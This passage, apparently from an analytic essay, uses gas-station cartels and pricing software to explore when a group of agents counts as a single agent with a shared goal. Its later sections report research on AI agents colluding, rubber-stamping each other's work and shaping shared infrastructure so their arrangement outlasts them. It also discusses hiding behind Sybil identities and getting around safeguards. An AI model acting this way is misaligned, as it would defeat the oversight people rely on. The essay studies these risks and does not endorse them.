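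The cartel meets all of these conditions. The software users meet some, since their prices respond to one another and each station can keep its price high only while the others do. But no owner intends for the three of them to keep prices high. Each wants a profit and would probably be glad if the other two stations closed.

The difference may show when something goes wrong. Bratman points out that people who share an intention have reason to help each other carry it out. Suppose a faulty sign shows a price 10 cents too low at one station. In a cartel, the other owners have reason to phone and ask what happened. Software that matches every cut would lower the other two prices within minutes. But cartel members who distrust one another might also retaliate before asking, so an investigator would need to see several such incidents.

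### Changing what an action achieves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

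Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up where it meant to go 75 percent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Heading right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and heading left finds it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time instead, these figures swap. A mouse that learns about the change and starts heading left is pursuing the cheese. One that keeps heading right may only have had a habit that happened to suit the old arrangement.

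Thermostats are a borderline case. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, by their definition, a trained program that no longer learns is usually an agent only together with its training.

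Pricing software that keeps learning from its sales would count as an agent, because it would adapt if customers responded differently, so each station in the software town may well contain one. To find out whether the three stations form a single agent, the investigator has to change what they can achieve together.

Suppose a wholesaler offers a bonus that would leave each station €500 better off if all three closed on a Sunday, but a station that closed without the others would lose €200. The cartel can discuss the offer and accept it, because it responds to what its members can achieve together. In the other town, each program responds only to what its own station can achieve, so no station has a reason to close first. Even if the software also controlled opening hours, and each program tried closing on one Sunday in 20 at random, all three would close together only about once in 8,000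 Sundays, or once every 150 years.

### Five further interventions

An investigator can change the shared instruction. If the cartel decides at a meeting to charge 5 cents less, all three prices fall. The software users have no shared instruction, so someone would have to persuade each owner separately to lower the price.

Cutting communication cleanly is harder. Both towns depend on stations seeing one another's posted prices, because otherwise nobody would notice a price cut. The investigator should therefore stop the meetings and phone calls but leave the prices visible. The cartel may keep charging the last agreed price for a while, so the test becomes informative when the wholesale cost of petrol changes. The owners then have to find a new price without talking, while the programs would adjust as usual.

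To remove the coordinating centre, the investigator has to remove the person who chairs the meetings and prevent anyone else from filling the role. If another owner takes over, the investigator has only carried out one more replacement test. If the owners fight over who takes over, as Mexican gangs did when they lost their leaders, the result reflects the handover.

Blocking a group's usual method tests whether it looks for another way to reach the same end. If a regulator caps the posted price, the cartel could agree to end loyalty discounts or reduce opening hours. But a station acting alone might also end its discounts if that raised its profit. Changes that are profitable only if every station makes them, such as closing on Sundays, are therefore the useful evidence of a shared goal.

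The last intervention removes the individual reward. Suppose a new motorway exit makes it profitable for one station to undercut the others, even if they lower their prices too. A cartel could pay that station to keep its price high, whereas a pricing program at that station would cut it. But behaviour can continue after its reward ends even when there is no plan. Many of Cahyono's AI agents kept approving each other's work after the points for doing so had stopped, because they remembered the habit. A group with a shared goal can also supply individual incentives itself. A soldier who would rather go home may stay because the army punishes deserters.

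| Intervention | Cartel | Separate owners with pricing software |
|---|---|---|
| Change the shared instruction | All three prices change | There is no shared instruction to change |
| Stop private contact but leave prices visible | Owners struggle to agree on a new price when costs change | Prices adjust as before |
| Remove the role of chair | Disruption until the owners find another way to agree | There is no such role |
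| Cap the posted price | Owners agree on other ways to raise their joint profit | Each station makes only changes that pay on their own |
| Make undercutting pay for one station | The others may pay it to keep its price high | It cuts its price |

Any single row can be misleading. Owners who have known one another for twenty years may settle on a new price without discussing it, and a program may learn so slowly that it looks committed. If the cartel pattern appears in several rows, especially those in which someone gives up a profit for the others, habit and individual incentives become much less plausible explanations.

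### Where the law draws the line

Competition law mostly depends on the second row of the table. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities have concentrated on explicit communication between competitors rather than on sellers' pricing rules or the high prices themselves. It is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, and when people set prices, the rules they follow are in their heads.

The cartel's minutes would therefore be strong evidence against it. In the other town, each owner bought software without consulting anyone, which Clark and Ershov say would not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions. Drivers could pay the same price for petrol in both towns but have a legal remedy only in the town with the cartel.

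The legal question is whether the owners agreed, while the interventions test what keeps the price high now. If the cartel has met for years and charging the high price has become a habit, stopping the meetings may not lower the price. An investigator who relied only on that intervention might wrongly conclude that the owners never made an agreement.

Pricing software allows another approach because its rules are in the code. Some economists have proposed that authorities identify rules that make collusion more likely and require companies to avoid them. Regulators could also test programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Such a test would need several kinds of simulated competitor, since Eschenbaum and colleagues found that programs could stop charging high prices when competing against an unfamiliar program.

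In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested two possible changes if evidence showed that algorithms were making collusion more common. In cases of prohibited conduct, companies might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed, and the law might also cover the firms that supplied the expertise. Neither proposal requires regulators to decide whether the sellers form a group. Their weakness is that honest sellers also often match a competitor's price cut.

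### When a process has a coordinator

Suppose the three owners in the software town have the same supplier. If its software pools private data from all three stations and uses it to recommend prices, the supplier may be coordinating sellers who have never met. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Clark and Ershov report that tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which makes pricing software for apartment buildings. The lawsuits claimed that RealPage helped owners coordinate on higher rents. Plaintiffs made a similar claim about software used by hotels in Las Vegas.

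Assad and colleagues couldn't see which software each German station used, so they couldn't tell whether a hub was involved. An investigator could restrict each copy of the software to its own station's records and public prices. If margins then fell, pooling the stations' data had helped to keep them up. If margins stayed high, the rules that each copy followed would be the more likely explanation. In either case, replacing the owners might have no effect, because the supplier is the actor whose replacement would matter.

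Copies of one AI model can also act alike without any coordinator. Lee's Gemini sellers all opened at the same price without negotiating it, and their shared training is enough to explain this. To distinguish such behavior from a plan, an investigator could disable one copy or give it a different task. The other copies would carry on with their own tasks if they merely behave alike, but they might divide up that copy's original work if they are coordinating.

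Even so, copies may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes work by Riedl in which researchers prompted AI agents to reason about what other agents might do. The agents organised themselves into goal-directed groups with stable, specialised roles that nobody had assigned.

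Reid and colleagues treat this as evidence of emergent collective agency, which they define as new capabilities or goals that a population of agents has but no single member has. They also cite the naming games of Ashery and colleagues, but these are weaker evidence of agency because a group that settles on the letter M isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. Riedl's groups come closer to agency by Pettit's standard, although the definition of emergent collective agency doesn't require them to find new ways to reach their goal when circumstances change.

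The definition also combines capabilities with goals, but a group can have one without the other. An economy can make pencils without a collective goal, although nobody in it could mine the graphite, fell the tree and mix the paint alone. The report cites a warning from Tomašev and colleagues that specialised agents might likewise acquire a dangerous capability together, even if each agent's own capabilities are below the level that would cause concern. The combined capability would be dangerous with or without a shared goal, but a group with a goal might also look for ways around a safeguard.

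A coordinator may hide by operating under many identities that seem independent, as in a Sybil attack. An investigator who replaced these identities one at a time might find that each replacement made almost no difference and conclude that the process was agent-agnostic, although replacing the one party behind them would change the outcome.

Coordination can also turn into a process that no longer depends on the agents who started it. Reid and colleagues describe how colluding AI agents might influence the reputation scores, tool lists and informal rules that newcomers rely on. Once newcomers treat these as normal, the arrangement could continue after the original agents had gone. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed agents taking over shared infrastructure this way on a large scale.

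One possible safeguard is to map which agents influence which others and look for concentrations of capability, though the infrastructure to do this in open environments doesn't exist yet. Such a map would help an investigator find a hidden hub, but the investigator would still have to intervene to learn whether the agents shared a goal.

### Is the process itself an agent?

Critch allowed that a process that corrects departures from its course could be said to have a goal of its own, but he advised against describing it that way because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. He also warned against anthropomorphising these processes and suggested looking for control loops that don't belong to any of the usual actors.

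There is a reasonable case for ignoring his advice. Kenton and colleagues cite Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system, which is roughly any part of the world that reliably ends up in one of a few states. The Production Web fits this definition well, since the obstacles differ from version to version but the story reaches the same end. List and Pettit defend talk of group agents partly because it explains events that would be hard to follow member by member, and treating a market as an agent could help in the same way.

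A process can be stable without searching for new means to an end. If someone dams a river, the water may still reach the sea by another route, but only because each part runs downhill. It will never climb a hill to reach a lower valley on the other side. Unlike water, the companies in the Production Web can plan, but each pursues its own profit. The web as a whole would have to do more to count as pursuing production. For example, without anyone organising them to do so, its companies might repeatedly accept losses that none could recover alone, because those losses raised the whole web's output.

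A defender could answer that the search happens through competition between companies. New companies try different methods, the successful methods spread, and the rest disappear. If a thermostat counts as an agent together with its designers, perhaps a market counts as one together with the selection that shapes it.

Kenton and colleagues use the way a system adapts to changed incentives to distinguish an effect it is trying to bring about from an incidental one. If human workers became cheaper than machines, companies in the Production Web would start hiring people again, because automation had been a means to profit. If a heavy tax made it unprofitable to use up the oxygen, companies would leave more of it in the air. They might lobby against the tax, but only to save money. By this standard, human extinction in the Production Web is a side effect. A group that wanted people to die out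 would respond to the tax by looking for another way to kill them.

Another difference, on Pettit's account, is that a group agent can authorise someone to speak for it and can make and keep promises. A government can therefore negotiate with a firm, but a price war has no representative who could sign an agreement. The companies involved could create one by forming an association with the power to bind its members, which they would also need to run a cartel.
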